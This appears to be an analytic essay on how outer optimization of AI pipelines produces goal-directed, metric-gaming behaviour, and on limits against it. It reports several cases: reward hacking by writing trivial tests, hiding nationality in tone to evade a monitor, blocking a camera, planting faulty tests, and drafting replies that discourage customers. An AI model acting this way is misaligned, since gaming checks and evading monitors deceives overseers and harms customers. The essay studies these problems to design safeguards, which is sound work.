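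Whether the frozen support pipeline qualifies as an optimizer depends on its code. If the checker sends drafts back until one agrees with the help page, the pipeline does a small search, but only for agreement with the page. If the harness writes 50 drafts and sends the one that a trained model rates least likely to lead to a reopened ticket, the pipeline searches for replies that keep tickets closed and meets the definition. A harness search could add the few lines of code this takes, as one added a route-finder to a game-playing agent. The resulting optimizer is weak, since it picks one of 50 drafts and stops. Engineers can also see the search in the code, whereas Hubinger and colleagues expect a search inside a network's weights to be hard to identify.

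They give a rough model of when tuning favours a product that searches. Suppose the tasks fall into N kinds that each need a different approach, and the outer search can apply P bits of selection. Producing a system that does x bits of its own searching on each task uses up f(x) of those bits, and the rest are spread over the N kinds. Each task then gets a total of

$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

bits. With invented values of P = 1,000 and f(x) = 5x², the best x is N/10. For 10 kinds of ticket, tuning should supply 99.5 bits per ticket and the pipeline's own search 1. For 100 kinds, tuning should supply 5 and the pipeline 10. Varied work therefore favours products that search for themselves, which fits the earlier finding that harness searches added planning for games and fixed plans for routine paperwork.

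Hubinger and colleagues suggest that building many narrow services, as Drexler proposed, would make mesa-optimizers less likely. General language models probably reduce this benefit. They can already plan to some degree, so f(x) is small because an outer loop only has to prompt them to do it. Resource limits can either discourage or encourage internal search. Penalizing running time discourages it, but capping prompt length may encourage it, since "find the reply most likely to keep this ticket closed" is shorter than a hundred rules for particular cases.

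### Conditions nobody tuned for

The generalization test requires a situation in which the intended outcome and its usual signs no longer occur together. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. In a new maze with blue doors and red objects, it might go to a door, go to something red, or fail altogether, and its training record isn't enough to predict which.

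The support desk has always counted a customer's silence as success. Suppose the company starts asking customers to confirm that their problem is solved, tells every component about the change, and counts unconfirmed tickets as reopened.

| What the tuning left in the pipeline | What happens under the new rule |
|---|---|
| A habit of discouraging replies | Customers stay silent and the score collapses |
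| Pursuit of the score | Replies press every customer to confirm, even if the problem remains |
| Pursuit of solved problems | Replies ask for confirmation and offer more help to anyone who can't give it |

A frozen pipeline tuned through its prompts and code would probably apply learned habits where they don't fit, much as Kim and colleagues' optimized classifier applied its rule for criminal charges to banking queries. Training a model's weights may teach it something more general. The models that Wei and colleagues trained to persuade a juror also invented more claims when selling houses. But the experiment doesn't show whether the models had learned a habit of inventing facts or were pursuing persuasion. To find out, researchers would need a setting where inventing facts makes persuasion less likely.

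If the search kept running, it would restore the support desk's score after some number of rounds, probably by pressing customers for confirmations if that was the easiest way to get them. This differs from what Krueger and colleagues tested with simple games, which was whether a learner gives up reward now for reward later. A search can keep optimizing its metric under new conditions without planning beyond the next comparison.

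### Is a network trained end to end a utility maximizer?

When Rohin Shah summarized Drexler's report in 2019, a reader asked why services could not learn through one another. For example, a text classifier, a keyboard's auto-correction and a translator might all use one language-modelling service and send their errors back to improve it. Where gradients can't pass directly, designers can describe the network as a stochastic computation graph, a diagram of calculations in which some steps draw random samples, and estimate the gradients as in reinforcement learning. The reader conjectured that any network of services that can be described this way is equivalent to some utility-maximizing agent once trained end to end. Shah broadly agreed that services could be trained through one another, but his main worry was again opacity.

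The conjecture depends on three assumptions that are missing from the description. The classifier, the keyboard and the translator have separate errors, so someone must choose weights to combine them into one number. Training must also find the maximum, but gradient methods usually stop where no small change helps. Finally, the network must stay fixed, and the reader admitted that it might not if services create other services.

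A more basic problem is that the word "some" makes the claim nearly empty. For any pipeline π that answers ticket x with reply π(x), define

$$u(x, y) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } y = \pi(x) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The pipeline maximizes u perfectly, but so would an untuned one. Hubinger and colleagues make the same point about the bottle cap, which is perfect at behaving like a bottle cap. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out conditions for rational choice which ensure that an agent acts as if it were maximizing expected utility. Drexler made the related point that a system satisfies these conditions if it does nothing or acts only once.

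To say something substantial, the conjecture has to name a utility function over outcomes, such as the number of closed tickets, before anyone observes the behaviour. It also has to hold across a range 𝓔 of conditions:

$$\pi_e \in \arg\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_e[u(\text{outcome})] \quad \text{for every } e \in \mathcal{E}$$

Here π_e is how the system behaves after it has encountered condition e. A frozen pipeline that gets no information about e behaves the same way in every condition, so it can satisfy this requirement only if one policy happens to be best in all of them. A pipeline with a running search comes closer, with the outcome metric as u, but its search is imperfect and it takes time to adapt. The conjecture is therefore most informative about systems that the causal and generalization tests already identify as having a goal, and end-to-end training alone does not give a pipeline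 one.

Drexler objected to treating a set of services as one maximizer, because there is no standard way to add up the utilities of several agents, and rational agents can reach results that leave all of them worse off. He thought some conflict was useful, such as when one service proposes plans and another criticizes them. His argument is good for services with separate objectives, but weaker when a company trains them all on one score. If the service that drafts replies and the service that checks them are both rewarded for closed tickets, training no longer rewards the checker for objecting to a reply that closes a ticket by making the customer give up.

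### Tropisms and will

Many writers on AI risk expect an agent with almost any long-range goal to try to survive, become more capable and gain resources, because these help with most goals. Drexler wrote in 2019 that networks of services move in the same directions with no agent planning it. Software survives by staying useful, services gain resources by earning them, and competition improves the technology. He called these movements tropisms, the biological term for responses like a plant's growth towards light. He argued that attributing a will to such a network is like attributing one to an ecosystem or an economy, which may be a helpful way to think but doesn't make the network equivalent to an agent.

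The support pipeline could also show tropisms. After a year of live tests, the surviving version might have more tools, more customer data and larger models than the original, because each addition raised the score. From outside, the pipeline would seem to be gathering resources. The company could test that impression by withdrawing its access to payment records. A frozen pipeline would do worse and stay worse, while a goal-directed system would look for another way to get the same information.

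A running search falls somewhere between the two, depending on what proposes the changes. If the changes are random, the comparison with an ecosystem fits. But a coding agent like Meta-Harness's plans its changes and can look for a way around an obstacle. It is also given the metric, so its instructions contain the goal that none of the pipeline's components received.

Drexler's concerns extended beyond tropisms. In *"Reframing Superintelligence" + LLMs + 4 years*, he wrote that his model anticipates a world where dangerous superintelligent agents could emerge "with relative ease, and perhaps unavoidably". He objected, however, to the assumption that advanced AI must itself take the form of such an agent.

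### Danger without an agent

The essay *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* argues that looking for an agent is looking for the danger in the wrong place. It describes a language model with no wants, no memory and only about ten seconds' worth of coherent thought. A user asks it for the best way to get many paperclips by tomorrow, and it suggests buying them online. When the user asks for something better, it writes a short script that queries the same model for ideas, asks it for code to carry out each idea, and runs the code. In the worse version of the story, the user runs the script. Some of the programs it generates detect that they are badly coordinated, rebuild themselves with a shared database and shut down competing programs.

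The model in the story would fail all three tests, and it was not trained to build agents. It wrote the script because a script was a good answer. The system that pursues paperclips forms around the model as prompts produce more prompts. On this view, a strong search for good answers will reach dangerous ones, and agents are only the easiest way for that to happen.

The story is a thought experiment, and several of its steps depend on luck. The code has to work with almost no testing, and a person has to run it. In a discussion of *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, some readers also rejected the separation of danger from agency. One argued that, on any reasonable definition of the two, agency is clearly not independent of optimization power. Another argued that agency is among the most generally powerful abilities because an agent can achieve a goal in many different environments,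 so a strong search will tend to find agents.

Optimized pipelines give some support to a weaker version of the essay's claim. The GPT-4o update that users preferred did harm, though no one showed that the model was pursuing return visits. But agency still affects what happens afterwards. OpenAI could withdraw that model, and the withdrawn version could not adapt to the decision. A live optimization loop scored on return visits could bring flattery back in a different form.

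### Do long tasks need training on the whole?

If parts trained on short tasks can together do long ones, companies have less reason to train or select whole pipelines on distant results. Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, argue that most of AI's power will come from systems with short-term goals. By these they mean tasks whose results people can judge on their own merits, such as designing a bridge or writing a program that meets a specification. They call a goal long-term if it needs planning over large scales of time, complexity and numbers of people. They attribute a goal to a system only if having that goal is the simplest explanation of the system's past actions.

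One of the three main supports for their argument is that extra skill helps less at longer horizons, because the world becomes unpredictable, as in weather forecasting. They cite Swedish army entrance tests, in which men who later ran companies with at least 250 employees averaged 6.7 for cognitive ability, compared with 7.4 for doctors. Such figures are weak evidence about systems whose abilities lie far outside the human range, and they reflect who gets the job, not who would do it best.

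Reinforcement learning also gets a weaker signal as tasks get longer. If each step has a 5% chance of leading to a dead end, 36% of 20-step attempts earn a reward, but only 0.6% of 100-step attempts do. This limits training that learns only from rare successes. Live selection avoids much of the problem because it averages results over thousands of customers, and even a poor version retains some of them. But it is slow, since a test of 90-day retention gives only one comparison every three months.

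Barak and Edelman also argue that a short-term objective will reliably produce a long-term goal only if the two are connected. They imagine an AI programmer that is rewarded for each task and also writes the tests for its later work. It could accept one bad score to plant a faulty test that makes future tasks easy, but training that rewards each task separately doesn't encourage this. That holds for the training they describe, but an outer loop that compared programmers by their total score over a month would reward planting the faulty test. Krueger and colleagues showed that selection can bring out such behaviour in much simpler learners. In a footnote, Barak and Edelman accept that short episodes might accidentally produce long-term goals, but they expect these to be easier to avoid than misaligned goals in a system built to have long-term ones.

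Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, replied that systems that work alone for long periods would probably get at least some end-to-end training. His examples were WebGPT, which OpenAI trained to answer questions by browsing, and an OpenAI agent that played Minecraft. As he recalled, both learned mostly without rewards and then had a little reinforcement learning on results. He expected such systems, like people, to have mostly short-term goals and a few long-term ones.

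Developers have since moved in the direction Kokotajlo expected while keeping part of what Barak and Edelman described. Moonshot trained Kimi's orchestrator on the final result but froze its sub-agents, so the long-range signal reached only the component that divides up the work. Cursor trains Composer on whole coding tasks. Barak and Edelman's remark that reinforcement learning had seen very limited success outside games no longer holds. Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) treats training for long-term goals as a source of risk whether the episodes are long or are short ones designed to induce long-term optimization, so freezing the sub-agents would not remove the concern about the orchestrator.

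Another participant in the exchange with Kokotajlo thought that a little training on results would mostly make a system better at sequences of ordinary, understandable steps. This participant expected trouble if developers penalized individual steps they disliked while still selecting for success, because that would train the system to hide its plan. The support company could cause the same problem without training any weights. If a reviewer rejects every prompt that openly tells the drafter to discourage replies, but the outer loop still keeps whichever version closes the most tickets, the surviving prompts will be the ones that discourage replies in words the reviewer does not recognize.

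## Ways to keep the outer optimization bounded

Rejecting bad prompts one at a time achieves little while the search still rewards what those prompts do. More durable limits change what the search scores, how hard it selects, what feedback it gets, what it may edit, and who decides when a change goes live.

### Charging for side effects

Drexler's conditions for safe tuning, a bounded task with penalties for resource use and off-task effects, limit the objective directly. But a company can penalize only the effects it measures. Suppose the support company phones a sample of customers whose tickets closed after they stopped replying and asks whether they gave up. A new style of reply raises the share of closed tickets by 2 points, and the company learns from the calls that it also raises the share of customers who gave up by 3 points. A search that counts only closed tickets keeps the new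 style. If the objective subtracts as much for each customer who gave up as it adds for each closed ticket, the style scores 2 − 3 = −1 and the search drops it. With a penalty less than two thirds as large, the search would still keep the style.

The main cost is the phone calls, and the system is not penalized for effects that nobody thought to ask about. Penalties also work better when combined with other measures, as Wei and colleagues found when they trained models to play the prosecutor.

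### Scoring advice as if people had taken it

Many components give advice, and a score for results then rewards two things at once, good advice and getting people to follow it. Drexler proposed in 2019 to optimize advice for its results *given that the client accepts it*. If a share p of customers try a fix, the fix works for a share v of those who try it, and a share w of the others recover anyway, the two scores are

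$$\text{results} = p\,v + (1-p)\,w, \qquad \text{results given acceptance} = v$$

The first score rises with p whenever v is greater than w, so pressing customers raises it. The second score doesn't contain p. The table assumes w is 20%.

| Reply | Customers who try the fix | Fix works if tried | Problems solved overall | Score given acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good fix, neutral wording | 50% | 80% | 50% | 80% |
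| Good fix, pressing wording | 90% | 80% | 74% | 80% |
| Weaker fix, pressing wording | 90% | 60% | 56% | 60% |

A search on overall results selects pressing wording, even when that means choosing a weaker fix over a good fix with neutral wording. Pressure does not raise the conditional score, and a search on that score always selects the good fix. Drexler adds that an adviser can offer several options with their costs, benefits and risks, and let the client weigh them.

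In the second row, pressure would have solved 24 more problems per hundred customers. The company gives up those gains unless it can find another, honest way to persuade people.

Estimating v from live records can also create a loophole. Suppose the good fix works for 95% of customers with a simple fault and 65% of those with a complicated one, and the two groups are equally large. A reply that discourages everyone with a complicated fault from trying the fix would raise the recorded success rate from 80% to 95%, though the fix is no better. The company could avoid this by having staff try the fix on a random sample of all tickets.

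Drexler himself doubted that developers would keep to the method under competition. If they measure success by demand for their systems' advice, competition favors the most appealing advice, which he compared to news stories that attract attention by being false. An A/B test on return visits also favors appealing advice, even if the company trained every component on a conditional score.

### Choosing at random among the good options

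Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer, a system that deliberately stops short of the highest score. *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Taylor worked, gives the example of a system that must make money on the stock market regardless of whether it causes a crash.

A quantilizer needs a distribution D of actions that people trust, such as the replies that experienced staff write. It ranks these by the proxy score, keeps the top fraction q, and draws one of them at random. Every action in that fraction becomes at most 1/q times as likely as before, and every other action becomes impossible. If Q is the new distribution and h(a) is the harm from action a, which is never negative, then

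$$\mathbb{E}_Q[h] = \sum_a Q(a)\,h(a) \;\le\; \sum_a \frac{D(a)}{q}\,h(a) = \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_D[h]$$

Expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times the harm of the trusted distribution, even if nobody knows which actions are harmful.

Suppose one staff reply in 1,000 makes an unauthorized promise that costs $500, or 50 cents per ticket on average. With q = 0.1, the average cost can't exceed $5 per ticket, and it reaches $5 only if all such replies rank in the top tenth. A system that always sends the highest-scoring reply could lose $500 on every ticket.

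Best-of-n selection has a similar bound. A reply can be chosen only if it is among the n drafts, so selection makes it at most n times as likely. But the quantilizer achieves a higher average score under the same bound. If scores follow a normal distribution, a random choice from the top tenth averages 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 1.54 for the best of ten drafts.

The bound applies to a single choice, but an outer loop makes many. If each of three rounds draws from the top tenth of variations on the last winner, a particular sequence of changes can become 1,000 times as likely as without selection. To keep a tenfold limit, the company would have to apply it to the whole year's search, which leaves very little room for selection in each round.

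The other difficulty is finding a distribution to trust. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilization to picking at random from a large heap of apples that contains one rotten one, and leaves open where trusted distributions come from. Replies written by experienced staff are a reasonable candidate, but prompts written by a coding agent that has read the metric are not. If a third of those prompts discourage customers, a limit of ten times that share is above 100% and rules nothing out.

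*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that quantilization's guarantee requires demonstrations that perform adequately on whatever the proxy leaves out, and a proxy that doesn't underestimate true performance by an unlimited amount. Where the proxy can badly underestimate good behaviour, plain imitation or full optimization has the better guarantee.

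Carey also trained quantilizers on human play in three simulated tasks. Ordinary reinforcement learning gamed the proxy in all three. In pinball, for instance, an agent could game it by trapping the ball between two bumpers, where it scored indefinitely. The quantilizers got a better true score than reinforcement learning in every task, but they clearly beat plain imitation in only one, where a simulated robot hops forward, and only at the strictest setting, q = 0.01. They did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two, including pinball, the only task that met the conditions for the guarantee. The experiments support quantilizing more as protection against gaming than as a way to improve on the people it copies.

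### Early stopping and budgets

Early stopping needs no trusted distribution, but it does need a measure of quality that the search doesn't use. Stopping when the score levels off can be too late, as Wahi points out. If the proxy has an error like that of proxy B in Wahi's numerical example, it is best not to optimize against it at all.

A divergence budget limits the average change in the system's behaviour, so a rare action can still become much more common. In the earlier example of an accounting fault, the faulty credit became 1,000 times as frequent at a tiny divergence. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 would limit the increase to a factor of ten, because its bound applies to each action separately.

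Prompt searches usually limit how much the prompt is edited, not how much the system's behaviour changes. Wahi's study of language-model judges describes a production system in which a program rejects any revision with more than two edited instructions or one new example. Such limits make each change easier to review, but one edit can replace a long passage, and fifty rounds can add a hundred edits. The optimizer's instructions also have to state the same limits. The program rejected two revisions because those instructions allowed up to three examples.

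### Judging the steps

A company can also train or select each component on how well it does its own step, instead of on the pipeline's outcome. This approach, called process supervision, involves splitting a long task into steps that make sense separately. Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun made the case for it in *The spectrum* (2022), written for the research organization Ought. They note that engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its deployment plan and the modules that made up the plan, though no one had observed the outcome of a similar launch. Process supervision applies the same standard to AI. *Thoughts on process based supervision* traces the idea mainly to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano.

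At the support desk, staff would judge whether the router's label is accurate and whether the drafter's reply answers the question. Neither component would score higher because customers gave up. Judging outputs this way also works where outcomes arrive too late to use, as with forecasts over decades.

Ought places Drexler's services between the two approaches because each service has a clear role in the larger system, but developers tune it for its own results. In another mixture, suited to business decisions, a system proposes only actions that look good to a human in advance, and a model trained on long-term metrics chooses among those that look about equally good.

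Step scores are proxies too, so a search can game them. In *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026), researchers trained a video-editing agent on the outcome plus a judge's score for each step. After about 30 updates, the step score kept rising while the outcome score fell. In 44.1% of runs, the agent kept gathering evidence until it ran out of turns, compared with 0.3% for training on outcomes alone. Reducing the step score's weight to zero between updates 20 and 30 fixed this. The agent then matched outcome-only training on three types of task (0.568 against 0.559), and on the fourth it improved by 0.141 instead of 0.050. Training after update 30 uses only the outcome, so the finished agent still has the usual incentive to game it.

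According to *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026), training on step rewards leads to the actions that are best for the outcome only if the total step reward ranks actions in a compatible order. Developers who trust their outcome metric want this condition to hold. But if the metric is faulty, step rewards that meet the condition also favor actions that exploit the metric, so they protect against gaming only where they rank actions differently from the metric.

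### One-step optimization with far-sighted approval

Google DeepMind researchers turned process supervision into a training method, which Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, tested on three small tasks. MONA stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with all the rewards that follow it. MONA credits action aᵢ in situation sᵢ only with

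$$r^{I}(s_i, a_i) + r^{A}(s_i, a_i)$$

where r^I is the immediate reward and r^A is an overseer's estimate, made in advance, of how much the action will help later. The system can still learn long plans, but only plans whose steps look useful to the overseer. An early step that secretly sets up a later trick earns nothing when the trick pays off.

In the first task, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, it wrote correct but trivial tests, which made its faulty code look good. With MONA, its measured reward was lower, but its code did better on separate, high-quality tests. Both methods used the same reward at each step.

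In the second task, a model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten text. The researchers had built the data so that nationality predicted the right answer perfectly, and a monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The ordinary learner conveyed it through tone, describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers swapped the nationalities, the ordinary learner's decisions changed, while the MONA model's did not. The monitor probably mattered little, because the ordinary learner behaved much the same in a run where the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality.

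The third task was a grid in which an agent could block a camera and then score twice. Agents that looked further ahead learned to block the camera, but the one-step agent didn't.

MONA's protection depends on how the approval score is produced. In the loan task, the researchers also tried computing the score by letting a frozen model make the decision and recording the result. The agent learned to slant its summaries so that the frozen model would use nationality, and the gaming returned. The local rewards in *Optimas* also come from running the later components and scoring the final result, so training a router on such a reward gives it a one-step objective without MONA's protection.

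MONA doesn't stop tricks that need only one step, such as a reply that discourages a customer from writing again. It also applies only to training within a component. If a company trains routers with MONA and keeps whichever closes the most tickets over a month, that selection brings back the long-term incentive, as it did among Krueger and colleagues' game-playing agents. Context swapping doesn't reliably fix this.

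There is little later evidence. In the original release, ordinary reinforcement learning gamed the camera task 91.5% of the time, and MONA with perfect approval never did. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) replaced the perfect approval with simple models trained to recognize intended and unwanted behaviour. The best run showed no gaming, but the agent did the intended task only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% with perfect approval. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and an agent that rarely succeeds at anything has little chance to cheat. The result shows that a usable learned overseer is hard to build, but leaves open whether one would stay safe with full training.

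Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA loses some performance. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move that baffled experts but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer who judged moves in advance would have discouraged it. The researchers advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025 and recommended better monitoring first.

### Fixing the interfaces and the evaluator

In the loan task, nationality passed between the steps through free text. A form with fixed fields would have excluded tone. The support company could have its router choose from twelve labels, which limits the information passed from the router to the retriever to log₂ 12, or about 3.6 bits, per ticket. A hundred-word note could carry hundreds of bits.

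Even the labels in a small vocabulary can change meaning, as when "account details" comes to mean "fetch the address history". To prevent this, staff could label a fresh sample of tickets each week, and the loop could reject any version whose labels agree with theirs less than, say, 95% of the time. Freezing one side while tuning the other, as with Kimi's sub-agents, also helps. The company loses any score gains from the private meanings, including some real improvements like the router's rule for customers who have moved.

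Optimizers also need an evaluator they can't edit. Wahi's production system divides the work so that no part can both propose a change and apply it. A critic diagnoses failures, an optimizer drafts a revision and a "teacher" model reviews it. None of them has tools or can see the files. A separate coordinator runs the tests and applies the change. Fixed programs check each revision before the teacher does, and the teacher can't overrule them. The test set also includes a canary, a deliberately impossible case like the one that exposed the copying, so a perfect score triggers an investigation.

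Over about 50 rounds, the programs rejected or reversed 13 changes. The teacher had approved six of these, but they made the agent worse, in one case cutting its pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%. The checks took almost no compute. On the largest test set, the three models used about 15,000 tokens to produce a revision, and running the tests used about 45 million.

Wahi acknowledges weaknesses in the system. The optimizer may revise a rejected change three times and remembers the objections, so it can learn what the teacher accepts instead of what works. The programs catch only the patterns they look for, and a selective cheat could fail the canary on purpose.

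YouTube sets a different boundary. Wang and colleagues' agents can change the ranking model's reward but not the business metrics.

### Fresh tests and human decisions

To keep a clean test, Wahi's system sets some cases aside at the start and reveals only the total score on them. In the largest run, the pass rate rose 11.1 points on the 81 cases used for tuning and 10.5 points on the 19 held out. Wahi treats this as good evidence that the gain was real, but a 10.5-point rise on 19 cases is a net gain of only two passes. Most of the other sets held out four to eight cases, and Wahi held out none from sets of fewer than 20.

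Even a total score leaks some information about the test set, so a company also needs a final test set that it uses only once. To find a fault in the judge, the company needs a different judge or a call to the customer, because fresh tickets won't expose it. In live tests, guardrail metrics add some protection.

People can decide on releases without taking part in every round of optimization. According to Drexler, taking part in a development loop slows it, but guiding it with objectives and monitoring it from outside need not. He applied this to basic AI research and expected applications that affect people directly to need much more human involvement. A support desk is one such application. YouTube runs roughly 100 experiments a week, too many for anyone to study closely, but only a few reach a launch decision. A reviewer could read the code or prompt behind each of those few as well as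 its metrics. OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o suggests that the reviewer also needs the authority to stop a release whose metrics look good.

### Agreeing on the changes in advance

In the United States, the maker of a medical device normally needs a new review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a significant change, which would stall software that retrains every month. Since December 2022, federal law has let the FDA authorize a "predetermined change control plan" together with the device. The maker can then make the changes listed in the plan without another application.

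In guidance finalized in December 2024, the FDA asks makers of AI software to include three things in a predetermined change control plan: a description of the intended changes, a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The device must keep its intended use. A maker that wants to make changes beyond the plan generally has to apply again.

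A support company could voluntarily write a similar plan. The plan might let the loop reword the drafter's prompt and move the checker's handover threshold between 50% and 70%, require a test on 500 fresh tickets before each release, and require human approval for any new tool, such as the power to issue refunds. These limits would stop the loop from widening a component's role. But the loop could still find a harmful wording within them, so the test has to check for one.

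The European Union's AI Act has a similar rule for "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, credit scoring and medicine. A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the Act's requirements. Changes that the provider set out at the first assessment don't count as substantial, even if the system keeps learning. The Act also requires providers of high-risk systems that learn after release to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs feed back into later inputs. This covers part of the problem that Krueger and colleagues studied, but a pipeline could drive away customers who ask hard questions without being biased in the usual sense. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed to delay them.

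An ordinary support desk would usually fall outside both sets of rules. It would still be subject to the AI Act's ban, in force since February 2025, on purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort people's behaviour and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. The ban covers techniques whether the distortion is their objective or only their effect, so it could apply to one that a search found and nobody intended. Lawyers could still dispute whether a method that no person chose is "purposefully" manipulative, and a customer who abandons a small refund has probably not suffered significant harm.

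### Which limits would companies keep?

A company is more likely to keep a limit that also protects its own interests.

| Limit | What the company gives up | Pressure to drop it |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen evaluator and fresh tests | Test cases and computing time | Low, since they also catch changes that lose money |
| Fixed interfaces | Gains from private codes | Moderate, and higher where data is plentiful |
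| Prices on side effects | Some apparent success, and the cost of measuring | High if rivals publish the unadjusted figure |
| Conditional scoring of advice | Results and sales that come from persuasion | High where revenue depends on demand |
| Quantilizing | The highest-scoring options | High, since the loss shows at once and the avoided harm doesn't |
| Process supervision and MONA | Strategies that overseers can't foresee | Rises as systems find better strategies than people can |
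| Change plans | Speed and unplanned improvements | High unless the law rewards having one |

Ought calls outcome-based optimization an attractor because a company can nearly always raise any one metric by tuning the whole system for it, and each such change makes the components harder to understand separately. Process-based systems could resist this if a reviewing component rejected every change that blurred another component's role. Ought thinks this defense would work only for individual systems, and only if people can draw a fairly clear line between components with their own role and those without one. At the support desk, the reviewer would have to reject the router's rule for customers who have moved, even though the rule solves more tickets.
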